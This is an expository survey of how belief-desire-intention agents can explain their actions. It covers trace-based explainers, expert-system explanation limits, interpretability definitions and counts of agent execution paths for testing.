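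How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the paths separate at the top of the tree and the filter keeps all six factors, including the preference between the two cards and Ann's absence. Neither of these helps explain why the agent did not go to the shop. The program keeps them because it retains every option at a relevant choice, even those unrelated to the foil. The filter is therefore cruder than the idea behind it, but it usually shortened long answers considerably in Winikoff's tests on random trees.

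The filter is more precise when the agent considers its options in a fixed order, as at a node of type *sone*. Suppose the go-home agent considers the train, then the bicycle, then the bus, and it takes the bus because no train is due and it is raining. The full answer includes both facts, but the answer to "why the bus instead of the bicycle?" includes only the rain, because the agent would have considered neither the bicycle nor the bus if a train had been due.

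People often ask "why did you do X?" with a foil in mind that they do not mention. The program then finds every action that could have come first if the agent had chosen differently at some "or" node above X. It computes a contrastive answer for each of these foils and combines the answers, leaving out a factor only if it is irrelevant to every foil. For the card question, going to the shop is one of the possible foils, so the combined answer again includes all six factors. People get the shorter answer only if they name the colleague's card.

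### Why the tree and the present state are not enough

These rules depend on knowing which conditions held when the agent made each choice. Winikoff tags every factor with a time in the definition, then omits the tags to keep the notation simple. This is harmless for the coffee agent, which passes through each node of the tree at most once.

Many agents have recursive plans, in which a plan for a goal includes that same goal as a later step. For example, a cleaning robot that comes with the Jason platform has the goal of checking a series of locations for garbage. If it finds none at its current location, it moves to the next one and adopts the goal of checking again. If it finds garbage, it picks the garbage up and carries it to a disposal point. The condition "there is garbage here" is true at some checks and false at others. A tree that records only one truth value for that condition cannot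 explain a run in which it had both.

The robot's current beliefs cannot fill the gap because, like the go-home agent's, they describe only the present.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), trace the resulting loss of information in a robot that fetches beer. The robot runs in cycles, each a pass through its reasoning loop:

| Cycle | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | the robot comes to believe that there is beer in the fridge |
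| 3 | its owner asks for a beer |
| 4 | it sets off for the fridge |
| 8 | it reaches the fridge, drops the belief that there is beer in it and orders five |

By the end, the robot's belief base contains no record that it ever expected to find beer. Davies and Esfandiari want it to answer the question "why did you order beer instead of getting one from the fridge?" Their program finds the plan that led to the order and the most similar plan that contains the foil (getting beer from the fridge). It compares their conditions and finds that the second plan needs beer in the fridge. It then searches backward through the log for the last event that made this condition false, and reports that the robot's belief that there was beer in the fridge was removed in cycle 8. Davies and Esfandiari calculate that Winikoff's method would also reduce its answer to the fact that no beer was available, but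 would not show when the robot found out.

The same log can show that a plausible answer is false. The plan that sent the robot to the fridge tests only whether the robot is already there, so the robot would have gone even if it had known the fridge was empty. Most people would guess that it went because it believed there was beer inside. The log shows that it did believe this at the time, but that belief was not why it went. A faithful answer therefore requires a record of both the agent's past beliefs and the conditions it tested.

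### AgentSpeaX: reasons computed from the record

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes explanations from an execution trace. It is designed for agents written in AgentSpeak(L), the language that Jason extends. At each step, the trace records what the agent believed, which plans it had selected and what it did. Every factor, whether a belief, a desire or a valuing, now carries a time. For example, B:(C, t) means that the agent believed C at time t.

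The rules are otherwise close to those for the tree. Suppose the agent selected a plan P at time s because P's condition held, and later performed an action that belongs to P or to a plan that P triggered. The explanation of that action then includes the belief that P's condition held, labelled with time s, even if that belief has become false by the time the agent acts.

Winikoff and colleagues try this on the cleaning robot. At time 1, the robot finds no garbage and moves to the next location. At time 2, it finds garbage and picks it up. When they ask why it picked up garbage at time 2, the listed output contains eight factors:

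- Two are conditions on the path taken: there was no garbage at time 1, and there was garbage at time 2.
- One is a ruled-out option: at time 2, the robot could not use its plan for locations without garbage.
- Five are desires, which form a chain from checking locations down to picking up the garbage.

The belief from time 1 belongs in the answer because the plan the robot chose at that time included checking again, which is how it found the garbage. The answer also needs the times, because the robot found no garbage in one place and then found some in the next, and without them those two beliefs would appear to contradict each other.

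AgentSpeaX also addresses the tree method's unsupported preferences. Jason normally takes the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, so choosing one plan over another need not express a preference. For Jason agents, the explainer reports that earlier plans were unusable, and adds a valuing only if the record contains information about preferences. This makes the answer more faithful, but the answer omits any reason the programmer had for the order of the plans. AgentSpeaX's answers still leave out failed attempts, because none of its three kinds of factor covers them.

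The explanations can go to other programs as well as to people. The framework adds two kinds of message, one to ask an agent why it did something and one to reply. The asking agent suspends the task that prompted the question until the reply arrives. If the trace does not contain the action at the stated time, the explainer returns an empty set, so an action the agent never took gets no explanation.

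### What has to be in the record

AgentSpeaX only works with a full trace. Yan and colleagues observe that existing BDI explainers typically rely on records made while the agent runs, as does their own system. Their system selects the logged events causally linked to the event in question, but "causal link" needs a separate definition for each level of explanation. The AgentSpeaX rules supply one exact definition.

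Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Traces* (2026), point out that a list of events is enough to check whether an agent obeyed its specification, but an explainer also needs the agent's beliefs at the moment it chose a plan. They modified Jason to log both events and beliefs without programmers having to change their agents' code. In one cycle of the cleaning robot's log, the belief base at first lists the robot's old location and no garbage. The robot's sensors then report a new location with garbage in it. All the entries for that cycle have the same clock time, so an explainer cannot use it to order them, and AgentSpeaX numbers the steps instead.

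Earlier research found that a log of changes to an agent's beliefs and goals is enough for a full trace, so the whole belief base need not be copied at every step. To find out what the go-home agent believed when it left the station, a program can start from its initial beliefs and replay every addition and deletion up to that moment. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) builds on this research with an approach that also lets a user ask about one logged event and then about the earlier event that explains it.

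AgentSpeaX makes several further assumptions:

- *Plans are fully instantiated.* A programmer might write one general plan for moving to any location. The trace must record the specific version the agent used, such as "move to location 3", because the rules do not work out what a general plan referred to on each occasion.
- *Each step is traceable to one plan.* If the same action appears in two plans, someone must label the two uses differently.
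- *Inferred beliefs are simple.* The explainer can report that a room was dirty because it contained debris, if the agent has a rule to that effect. It cannot follow longer or more complicated chains of inference.
- *Some internal actions do not count.* An internal action is code that runs inside the agent, such as a calculation. The explainer ignores it if nobody has described what it requires and what it does, unless its effects show up in the trace.

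Winikoff and colleagues argue that these assumptions can make an explanation longer or less detailed, but never incorrect. That is right about the individual factors, but a list of true factors can still mislead by leaving out the important one. For example, a delivery robot might run an undescribed piece of code to decide which door to use. Asked why it went to the back door, it might truthfully reply that it wanted to deliver a parcel and was holding the parcel, without explaining why it chose that door.

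AgentSpeaX does not yet fully handle plans triggered by a change of belief, such as a robot's plan to stop when it notices a person. This is a significant gap because engineers wanted BDI agents partly for their ability to react to events. To explain such plans properly, the explainer would need to link the change of belief to its cause.

The cleaning robot test was also not fully automated, because the researchers translated the record of the Jason run into the explainer's format by hand. Ancona and colleagues expect this step to be easy to automate, and it does not affect the reasoning that follows. The test therefore supports a conditional form of the optimistic view's central claim: if the record contains the agent's reasons, a program can generate a faithful answer without guessing what the agent was thinking.

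Even a detailed log may not record how an agent chose between two usable plans. Davies and Esfandiari point out that their method cannot always explain the choice in such cases. The go-home agent's choice of the train over the bus is one example.

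## The view that explicit beliefs and plans are only raw material

The go-home agent walks to the station before checking whether the train is running on time. A passenger might reasonably ask why it didn't check before leaving. A perfect trace would show the walk, the check and the plan that puts them in that order, but not the reason for the order. The agent may be unable to look up train times from anywhere else, or the programmer may never have thought of checking earlier. Because of gaps like this, several researchers treat readable beliefs and plans as material for an explanation rather than as the explanation itself. The gap isn't caused by the agent's size, since it exists even in an agent with three plans.

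### What expert systems could not explain

The builders of expert systems met the problem first. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections by applying if-then rules that specialists had helped to write. Whenever it asked the doctor a question, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Each WHY leads to a higher goal:

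1. The answer would help to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed.
2. That would help to determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids.
3. That would help to determine which organisms are causing the patient's meningitis.

At each step, MYCIN also printed the rule it was trying to apply, which is much like climbing a goal-plan tree. These explanations were faithful, but they proved inadequate when Clancey used the same rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students.

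The students lacked, among other things, the justifications for MYCIN's rules. One rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug is deposited in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this reason, so nobody had included it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that when he was new to the project, he understood every word of this rule but couldn't see why it was correct.

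The order of the conditions within a rule could also matter. Some rules tested whether the patient was over 17 before testing for alcoholism, because their writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. A reader couldn't distinguish this from two unrelated tests in an arbitrary order. But the order of the rules had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried them by number, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. A student who asked why the program considered one disease before another might be looking for a strategy that didn't exist.

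Clancey argues that writing the missing reasons into the rules would make them worse at diagnosis. Doctors often can't confirm each step by which an infection developed, and may work out how bacteria entered the body only after making the diagnosis. Experts also skip steps that are the same in every case to save time. Knowledge that suits acting may therefore not suit explaining, and a program that has to do both needs both kinds of knowledge.

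Clancey tried this out with a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation for a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium was that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. This justifies the rule and is much more informative than the rule itself, but it doesn't describe MYCIN's reasoning, which contained no such steps. Such justifications can also be memorable but false. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose, an explanation biologists have since discredited.

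In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. In informal trials, medical students and fellows asked questions aloud as they used the program. Some asked how it had calculated something, others why its advice was reasonable, and others what its own questions meant. Translating the program's code into English could answer only the questions about calculation.

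For example, when a user asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, its answer was that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The answer left out the medical reason, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. A BDI agent's chain of desires has the same form as the program's answer.

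The translated code also included too much detail. An account of a thyroid check described adding an entry to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor would mainly want to know that the program was about to lower the dose, which the account only implied.

Swartout's solution was to have a program write the adviser and keep a record of how it did so:

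1. A person supplies medical facts, such as that low potassium and high calcium each add to digitalis's effect on the heart's rhythm.
2. A person also supplies general principles, such as that if a patient has a condition that makes a drug more dangerous, the dose should be lower.
3. The program-writer matches the principle to the facts. It finds two such conditions, low potassium and high calcium, and writes a check for each.
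4. It saves the matches, and the explainer uses them to justify the checks.

The new version could explain its question about calcium by describing the danger to the heart. Van Lent and colleagues suggested something similar two decades later for their simulated soldiers. This approach takes much more work than logging, because someone first has to write down the facts and principles. The principles also remain unexplained, although most doctors would not need to ask why a riskier drug calls for a smaller dose.

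How much needs explaining depends on who is asking, which is another reason why the program's data can't already contain the explanation. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) describes a system that advises programmers to replace one command with another because the replacement works on any "generalized variable". The advice and the reason for it are the same for every user, but the system adds a definition of the term if its record of the user shows that they don't know it.

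### What a BDI agent's structures leave out

BDI plans have similar gaps. The go-home agent cycles only if it isn't raining. The programmer may have been worried about slippery roads or about wet clothes, and a passenger with good waterproofs would want to know which. The agent stores only the condition, not the reason for it, and would behave the same in either case.

When an agent takes the first usable plan, as in Jason, the order of the plans is just as hard to interpret. The file would look the same whether the programmer deliberately listed the plan that uses the fewest resources first or typed the plans in the order they came to mind.

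A BDI plan at least separates its conditions from its steps, so a reader can tell a test from a subgoal, which was not always possible in MYCIN.

In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues make a different objection, that BDI agents "cannot justify how an intention was formed". They argue that an agent that moves from desire to intention in a single step has little to report about the change, so they use a model by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri in which a goal must pass through four stages.

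| Stage | What the agent considers | Status of a goal that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | whether it has a reason to want the goal | active (a desire) |
| Evaluation | whether there is a reason not to pursue it, such as that it is impossible | pursuable |
| Deliberation | whether it conflicts with other goals, and which of them the agent prefers | chosen |
| Checking | whether the agent has a plan it can use now | executive (an intention) |

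At each stage, the agent constructs arguments for and against the goal and saves them. In one example, the agent decides whether to take a man to hospital or send him to a shelter. An argument for the hospital might be that he has a broken bone and is therefore badly hurt. An opposing argument might be that the break is only in his arm. If the bone has come through the skin, that defeats the opposing argument and the hospital goal becomes active. A complete explanation includes all of these arguments, while a partial one includes only those the agent accepted.

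The objection is right about the go-home agent, but mainly because that agent doesn't deliberate, rather than because it can't report its deliberation. It receives a goal as an event and looks for a plan. The four-stage model gives an agent more decisions to make, and therefore more reasons to report. But someone still has to write the rule that an open fracture is a severe injury, and the agent can't justify that rule any better than MYCIN could justify its tetracycline rule.

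Plan steps can also call ordinary program code, about which the agent may have no beliefs or goals. The beer-fetching robot, which Yan and colleagues also use as an example, limits its owner to ten beers a day. When it refuses a request, one step joins several pieces of text into a message, and the log records only that this step "finished".

That message is wrong. According to it, the Department of Health does not allow more than ten beers a day, but the robot's rule refuses a beer only if the owner has already had *more* than ten, so an owner who has had ten gets an eleventh. Swartout warned that explanations programmers write in advance carry this risk, because people can change the text and the code independently. The example also gives the optimistic view some support, since anyone who reads the robot's rule can find the mistake, although the owner can't find it from the message alone.

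### Four abilities and three elements

Langley, Meadows and colleagues write in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017) that some early expert systems simply replayed their chains of reasoning, which led William Swartout and Johanna Moore to call in 1993 for more sophisticated explanations. Langley and colleagues extend that call to agents that act over a long period and explain their actions afterwards, such as a military robot at a debriefing. They list four abilities such an agent should have. A plain BDI agent, with no log or explanation program, does not do very well on them.

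| Ability | What a plain BDI agent offers |
|---|---|
| Explain its choice of plan, including the alternatives and what it expected from each | Context conditions show which plans were usable. It often stores no reason for choosing among them and no expected results. |
| Report what it did, in more or less detail, and relate this to its goals and inferences | The goal-plan tree provides the levels of detail, but the agent keeps no record of past actions. |
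| Explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done in other situations | It can switch plans after a failure, but discards the list of plans it tried. It has no procedure for exploring other situations. |
| Communicate in terms people find familiar | Beliefs and goals provide such terms if the programmer named them well. |

Langley and colleagues had in mind agents that search for their own plans, whereas most BDI agents choose from a library of prewritten plans. The first ability is therefore easier for a BDI agent, because it has fewer alternatives to describe. But the programmer did much of the planning, and the agent can't retrieve that reasoning.

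They also list three elements an explainable agent needs. It must represent its knowledge and choices in a form that supports explanation, including the criteria behind each choice. It needs an episodic memory, which records what it considered, what it did and what went wrong. And it must be able to understand a question, find the relevant part of that memory and report it clearly. A plain BDI agent has much of the first element and neither of the others. AgentSpeaX's trace and rules supply much of what is missing, but they are additions to the agent.

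In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. They also noted that an agent could have all of them and still explain itself badly.

### One refusal told at three levels

Even with a log, someone has to turn it into language that suits the listener. Yan and colleagues propose three levels of explanation, for developers who write the code, designers who plan how the agents should work, and end users. The explanation of the robot's refusal of a beer is quite different at each level.

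| Level | Main events in the refusal |
|---|---|
| Developer | A reasoning cycle starts; a message arrives; a goal is created; the robot selects a plan and creates intention 59; two pieces of internal code finish; the goal is removed because it "is achieved". |
| Designer | The robot adopts the goal that its owner has a beer; no plan for it is applicable; an intention handles the failure with the plan "too_much_beer"; the robot tells its owner. |
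| End user (not built) | The robot receives a request for beer, finds that the daily limit rules it out, and refuses. |

The developer's version needs translating because it records the goal of having a beer as achieved, although the owner never got one. Jason programmers can understand that the goal counts as achieved because the plan for handling the failure ran to the end. Anyone else would probably conclude that the robot had delivered the beer.

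The designer's version corrects that impression. But its answer to "why did the robot tell its owner that?" is that an intention was handling a failure using the plan "too_much_beer", and only the plan's name hints at a limit.

Each level has its own set of events. Every designer-level event maps to at least one event in the developer's log, so the translation cannot introduce events with no basis in the log. Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree. If the owner's request explains the robot's trip to the fridge at the designer level, the logged events behind the request must be part of the explanation for the logged events behind the trip. This lets people ask questions at one level without understanding another, and it is a sensible way to simplify an explanation while keeping it faithful.

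Yan and colleagues built the developer and designer levels, but the end-user level was still future work in their 2026 summary. They would base it on use cases, which are written descriptions of how a person and the system should interact. The use case for fetching beer, for example, includes checking the daily limit, an event that an owner would understand. Somebody has to write these descriptions for each application and connect them to the agent's events. Everyday talk of beliefs and goals was supposed to help end users most, but the existing structures need more added to them for end users than for developers or designers.

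### Recording reasons at the moment of decision

Another approach is to build agents so that every decision leaves a record of its reasons. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, propose a design pattern for this, meaning a standard solution that programmers can adapt to a recurring problem. They call it TriQPAN, after its five steps: trigger, query, process, action and notify. When an agent selects a plan, it works like this:

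1. *Trigger.* An event, such as a goal becoming active, starts the decision.
2. *Query.* The agent looks up the goals that need a plan and the plans it could use.
3. *Process.* It compares the plans and chooses one.
4. *Action.* It attaches that plan to the goal.
5. *Notify.* It issues an event that records the trigger, the information it looked up, the criteria it applied and what it did.

The notification from one decision can trigger another, so adopting a goal leads to activating it and then to selecting a plan. A decision can depend only on its trigger and the information it looked up. Someone with a complete record can therefore repeat the decision later and check that the result is the same, much as Johnson's Debrief reran a pilot's choices.

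Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into the part of the agent language SARL that handles goals, so programmers who use it get these records with little or no extra work. They tried it on Winikoff's coffee agent. When asked why it chose the kitchen, the agent listed its options with their ratings: 30% for the kitchen and 0% for both the office and the shop. Rodriguez and colleagues call this answer "obscure".

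The stored record is more helpful. The kitchen's rating is 0.3 for bad coffee, times 1 for no cost, times 1 because a staff card is available. The office's rating is 0 because Ann is out. If she had been in, its better coffee would have given it a rating of 0.5, and the agent would have preferred it. A program could turn this into "I would have gone to Ann's office, but she was out", which is a good explanation. But the record doesn't include the programmer's reason for valuing bad coffee at 0.3 rather than 0.1, and the ratings alone don't distinguish an impossible option from a terrible one.

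Another weakness of the pattern is that it records criteria separately from the code that applies them. In the published code for selecting a plan, one line stores the text "highest applicability" as the criterion and another picks the plan with the highest rating. If a programmer changed the second line but not the first, the agent would record a false reason for every choice, which is the same problem as the beer robot's message. Repeating the decision would not reveal the error, because the agent would make the same choice and record the same false reason. Generating the description from the code that makes the choice would be safer.

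Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024), in *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, acknowledge that recorded information can be ambiguous. Programmers often leave the meaning of a belief implicit, such as whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or what counts as "high". They want agents to provide these meanings along with the data, and argue that explainability should be part of the design from the start.

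### How much the explicit structure still helps

People who consider BDI agents explainable by construction can accept most of these points, but they reply that records and translations are much easier to add when the agent's reasons already exist as symbols. Yan and colleagues could attach a logger to each Jason agent because the language already has distinct events for adopting a goal and selecting a plan. With a neural network, they would first have had to discover which parts represented the owner's request.

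This reply is convincing for the history of a decision, which includes what the agent believed, which plans it could use and which it chose. A general-purpose tool can record all of that for any agent written in the same language. But it is less clear that the explanations depend on beliefs, desires and intentions. Rodriguez and colleagues also applied their pattern to a search-and-rescue drone that simply reacts to events, without a goal-plan tree. The drone could still explain why it was heading for a different object from one it had detected: it identifies the closest object first. Much of the advantage seems to come from a person having written the decisions out in named steps, as in many other programs. The BDI design adds a standard set of names for those steps and a hierarchy that connects them to goals.

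The reply works less well for the reasons behind the design, because these were never in the agent. A programmer can attach a reason to a symbol, such as a note on the rain condition, but someone still has to supply it. Clancey came to see even a good justification as a design rationale, which records what was wrong with an earlier version and changes as people use the system, rather than as a permanent fact about a rule. He also concluded that whether a representation is a "glass box" depends on how the design relates to the practices of the people who use it, and is not an inherent property of the representation. On that view, the same go-home agent, with the same data, could be transparent to its programmer and puzzling to its passenger.

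Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover some of the missing reasons by linking an agent's explanations to its requirements, written as short user and system stories. If the go-home agent's requirements included "as a passenger, I want to arrive dry", an explainer could connect the rain condition to that wish, and the passenger with good waterproofs would know they could safely object.

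## The view that transparency belongs to small systems

Someone can read the go-home agent's three plans in a minute and work out most of what it might do. If the agent had 500 plans, each could be just as clearly written, but nobody could keep them all in mind. Unlike the missing reasons behind a plan, this problem gets worse as the agent grows. A large enough set of readable rules could be as hard to follow as a neural network, so the use of symbols may matter less for transparency than it seems to.

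### Lipton's argument

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes the general argument about machine-learning models. Researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, so Lipton separates three things they might mean by a transparent model:

- *Simulatability.* A person can take the input and the model and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
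- *Decomposability.* Each input, number and calculation in the model has an intuitive explanation.
- *Algorithmic transparency.* People understand the procedure that trained the model, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Any kind of model stops being simulatable once it is large enough, because people can follow only so many steps. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but the limits of human thinking keep that disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that no kind of model, including rule-based systems and decision trees, is "intrinsically interpretable", and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

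A BDI agent chooses its actions by rules, so the argument applies to it. But growth reduces decomposability much less. The condition "it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle" means the same thing in a library of 3,000 plans as in a library of three. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a large BDI agent is transparent and both be right, which is why Lipton wants anyone making a claim about interpretability to define the term first.

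Simulatability can refer to the whole model or to a single use of it. A decision tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million endpoints, far too many for anyone to take in, but any one case passes through only 20 questions, which most people could follow. The gap between the whole model and a single path is much wider in BDI agents.

### Counting the successful runs

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how quickly a BDI agent's behaviour space grows, to find out whether testing could assure engineers that the agent works. They counted the paths through the program because one long-standing but demanding standard requires tests to cover every path. Anyone trying to foresee everything the agent might do, one run at a time, would have to consider the same number of paths.

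They worked with idealised goal-plan trees that have the same shape throughout. Three numbers describe such a tree:

- *j* is the number of usable plans for each goal.
- *k* is the number of subgoals in each plan, except that plans at the bottom have none.
- *d* is the depth, meaning the number of layers of goals.

Suppose at first that nothing ever fails. A goal needs only one of its plans, so the ways of achieving it are the *sum* of the ways of carrying out each plan. A plan needs all its subgoals, so the ways of carrying it out are the *product* of the ways of achieving each subgoal. A bottom plan can succeed in just one way. Working upward from there:

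- At depth 1, the goal has j plans with one way each, which makes j ways.
- At depth 2, each top plan has k subgoals with j ways each, which makes j^k. There are j such plans, so the total is j × j^k, or j^(k+1).
- At depth 3, each of the k subgoals has j^(k+1) ways, and the total is j^(k²+k+1).

Each new layer adds the next power of k to the exponent. For k greater than 1, the number of successful runs is therefore

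j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)).

The exponent is the number of choices the agent makes in one run: one at the top, k in the next layer, k² in the layer below, and so on. Each choice has j options. With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, a tree of depth 2 has three choices and 2³ = 8 successful runs. At depth 3 there are seven choices and 2⁷ = 128 runs. Adding a third plan to every goal in the depth-3 tree raises the number of runs to 3⁷ = 2,187. Adding a fourth layer instead raises it to 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

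### What failure handling adds

An agent that can recover from failures has many more possible runs, because it may reach the same goal after many different setbacks. The tree with j = k = d = 2 is small enough to work through by hand. Each upper plan has one action before its two subgoals, one between them and one after, and each bottom plan is a single action. The tree has five goals, ten plans and 14 actions, and any action may fail.

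1. *A bottom plan* has one way to succeed and one way to fail.
2. *A lower goal* has two bottom plans, X and Y. It can succeed in four ways: X works, Y works, X fails and then Y works, or Y fails and then X works. It can fail in two ways, because both plans must fail and the agent may try either one first.
3. *An upper plan* has five steps: action, goal, action, goal, action. It succeeds in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It fails in one way at the first action, two at the first goal, four at the middle action, 4 × 2 = 8 at the second goal and 4 × 4 = 16 at the last action. That makes 31 ways to fail.
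4. *The top goal* has two upper plans. If the first one the agent tries works, there are 2 × 16 = 32 possible runs. If the first fails and the second works, there are 2 × 31 × 16 = 992. The total is 1,024 successful runs. Both plans fail in 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 ways.

Failure handling has turned 8 successful runs into 1,024, and in 992 of them the agent abandons its first plan for the top goal. The numbers multiply again with each further layer, because any failed run of one plan can be followed by any successful run of another. At depth 3, the tree has 21 goals and 42 plans, which would fit on a few printed pages. Failure handling raises its number of successful runs from 128 to 6,332,669,231,104, and there are also about 18 trillion failed runs.

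Winikoff and Cranefield give figures for three larger trees too:

| j, k, d | Goals | Plans | Successful runs without failure handling | Successful runs with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 42 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 273 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 518 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 471 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

They had expected deeper and broader trees to allow more runs, but the size of the effect of failure handling surprised them.

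Many of these runs contain an unrealistic number of failures. In the hand-worked example, only 80 of the 1,024 successful runs have fewer than two failed actions. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore made a second count, limited to runs in which at most a tenth of the actions fail. For the 91-goal tree, this leaves about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful runs, a tiny fraction of the original number but still far too many to check one by one.

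### The cost of robustness

Turning off failure handling would remove most of these runs, but it would also make the agent much less reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how often an agent would fail to achieve its top goal if it had three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and a 5% chance of failure for each action.

| Depth | Chance of failing without failure handling | Chance of failing with failure handling |
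|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.86% |

At depth 4, a run without setbacks takes 79 actions. An agent that cannot recover succeeds only if all 79 work, which has a probability of 0.95⁷⁹, or less than 2%. An agent with failure handling has three plans to try at every goal, so it can recover from most setbacks at the goal where they occur. Its chance of failing hardly grows with depth.

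The 0.86% figure depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the agent always has another usable plan until it has tried them all. If there is a 5% chance at each attempt that none of the remaining plans is usable, the agent fails 16.5% of the time. The second is that actions fail independently. A storm that stops both trains and buses would make the go-home agent's backup plan much less useful than it is in this calculation.

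Winikoff and Cranefield consider keeping trees shallow and sparse, or disabling failure handling, but point out that either would sacrifice the flexibility and robustness that make BDI agents worth using. Engineers who kept an agent simple to keep it transparent, as Lipton's argument might suggest doing, could make it fail much more often in a changing world.

### Whether real agents are like this

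Winikoff and Cranefield call their assumption of perfectly regular trees "clearly unrealistic", and they checked their model in several ways. They first built two small trees in JACK, a widely used BDI platform, and ran every combination of choices and failures. The platform produced 6 different runs for one tree and 162 for the other, as their model predicted. This confirms that they described the execution cycle correctly, but not that engineers build perfectly regular trees.

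The industrial example is a tree from a 2008 paper by Burmeister and colleagues, who had built a prototype for managing business processes at the carmaker Daimler. The tree has 57 goals, and the agent chooses between plans only at the lowest level. Without failure handling, it allows 294,912 successful runs. With failure handling, it allows about 10¹² if each lowest-level plan has one action and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each has four. That is far fewer than the regular tree with 91 goals allows, but still too many for anyone to test them all. Only one application was counted because few companies publish enough detail.

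Burmeister and colleagues offer more direct evidence of how people cope with such a system, as they found it a major challenge to define context conditions that worked in all ten of their test scenarios. They attributed the complexity partly to the model's size but mainly to its dependencies. Context conditions could use about 100 variables, and changing one that appeared in many conditions could affect much of the process. Some plans also switched goals on or off through settings that the goal hierarchy did not show. Even without a huge number of plans, an agent may thus become hard to follow because many of its plans depend on the same few beliefs.

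Winikoff and Cranefield tested whether the counts are high simply because any program has many paths. They compared their agents with ordinary programs made of statements and if-else choices, excluding loops from both. An ordinary program with 62 statements, as many as the 21-goal agent has actions, can have at most 6,973,568,802 paths. The agent has about 900 times as many successful runs. Few ordinary programs come near their maximum. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the median is 4. Explicit goals and plans therefore do not make all of an agent's behaviour easier to foresee than an ordinary program's, and retrying makes the agent's behaviour considerably harder to foresee.

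The totals depend heavily on how the agent selects its plans. Winikoff and Cranefield let it try them in any order, since different plans may be usable at different times. If every plan were always usable and the agent always tried them in the same order, the method above would give about 12.5 million successful runs for the 21-goal tree, instead of 6.33 trillion. But the count also leaves out some runs, such as those that interleave several intentions, because it assumes that the agent finishes one subgoal before starting the next.

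### Testing every branch instead of every run

Engineers often settle for a weaker standard called branch coverage, in which the tests together take each branch of the program at least once. Suppose an agent has to travel to town and then home, and can cycle or take the bus each way. Two tests cover every branch, one in which the agent cycles both ways and one in which it takes the bus both ways. Covering every path takes four tests. With ten trips in a row, branch coverage would still need two tests, while path coverage would need 1,024.

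*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) finds that branch coverage takes few enough tests to be practical. The 21-goal tree needs 141 tests, although it has about 25 trillion runs if failed ones are included. Disabling failure handling hardly reduces the number of tests, so by this standard it makes an agent hardly any harder to test.

Winikoff also compared these agents with ordinary programs of the same size, this time including exception handlers, the code that runs when something goes wrong. Studies of real software had found that handlers make up 0.25% to 1% of statements. The table uses 1% and gives the largest number of tests such a program could require.

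| Goals in the agent's tree | Tests to cover the agent's branches | Most tests for an ordinary program of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 141 | 122 |
| 91 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 259 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 157 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

The agents usually need more tests than the ordinary programs, but the gap is small compared with the path counts, and in one case the ordinary program needs more. The two agents that need the most tests have three plans per goal rather than two, so the number of plans per goal matters more here than the number of goals.

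Branch coverage can miss faults that depend on history. In the travel example, neither test has the agent cycle to town and take the bus home, so neither reveals that this trip would leave its bicycle behind. If the agent still believed the next morning that it had a bicycle, it would choose a plan that could not work. Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, warns that branch coverage is regarded as a minimum even for ordinary software, and that agents may need the stricter standard because their past actions affect what happens later.

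### Predicting every run and explaining one

The main reply to the argument from size is that an explanation usually concerns what the agent has already done. Winikoff's procedure, for example, uses the goal-plan tree and the record of a single run, so it does not need to consider the trillions of other possible runs.

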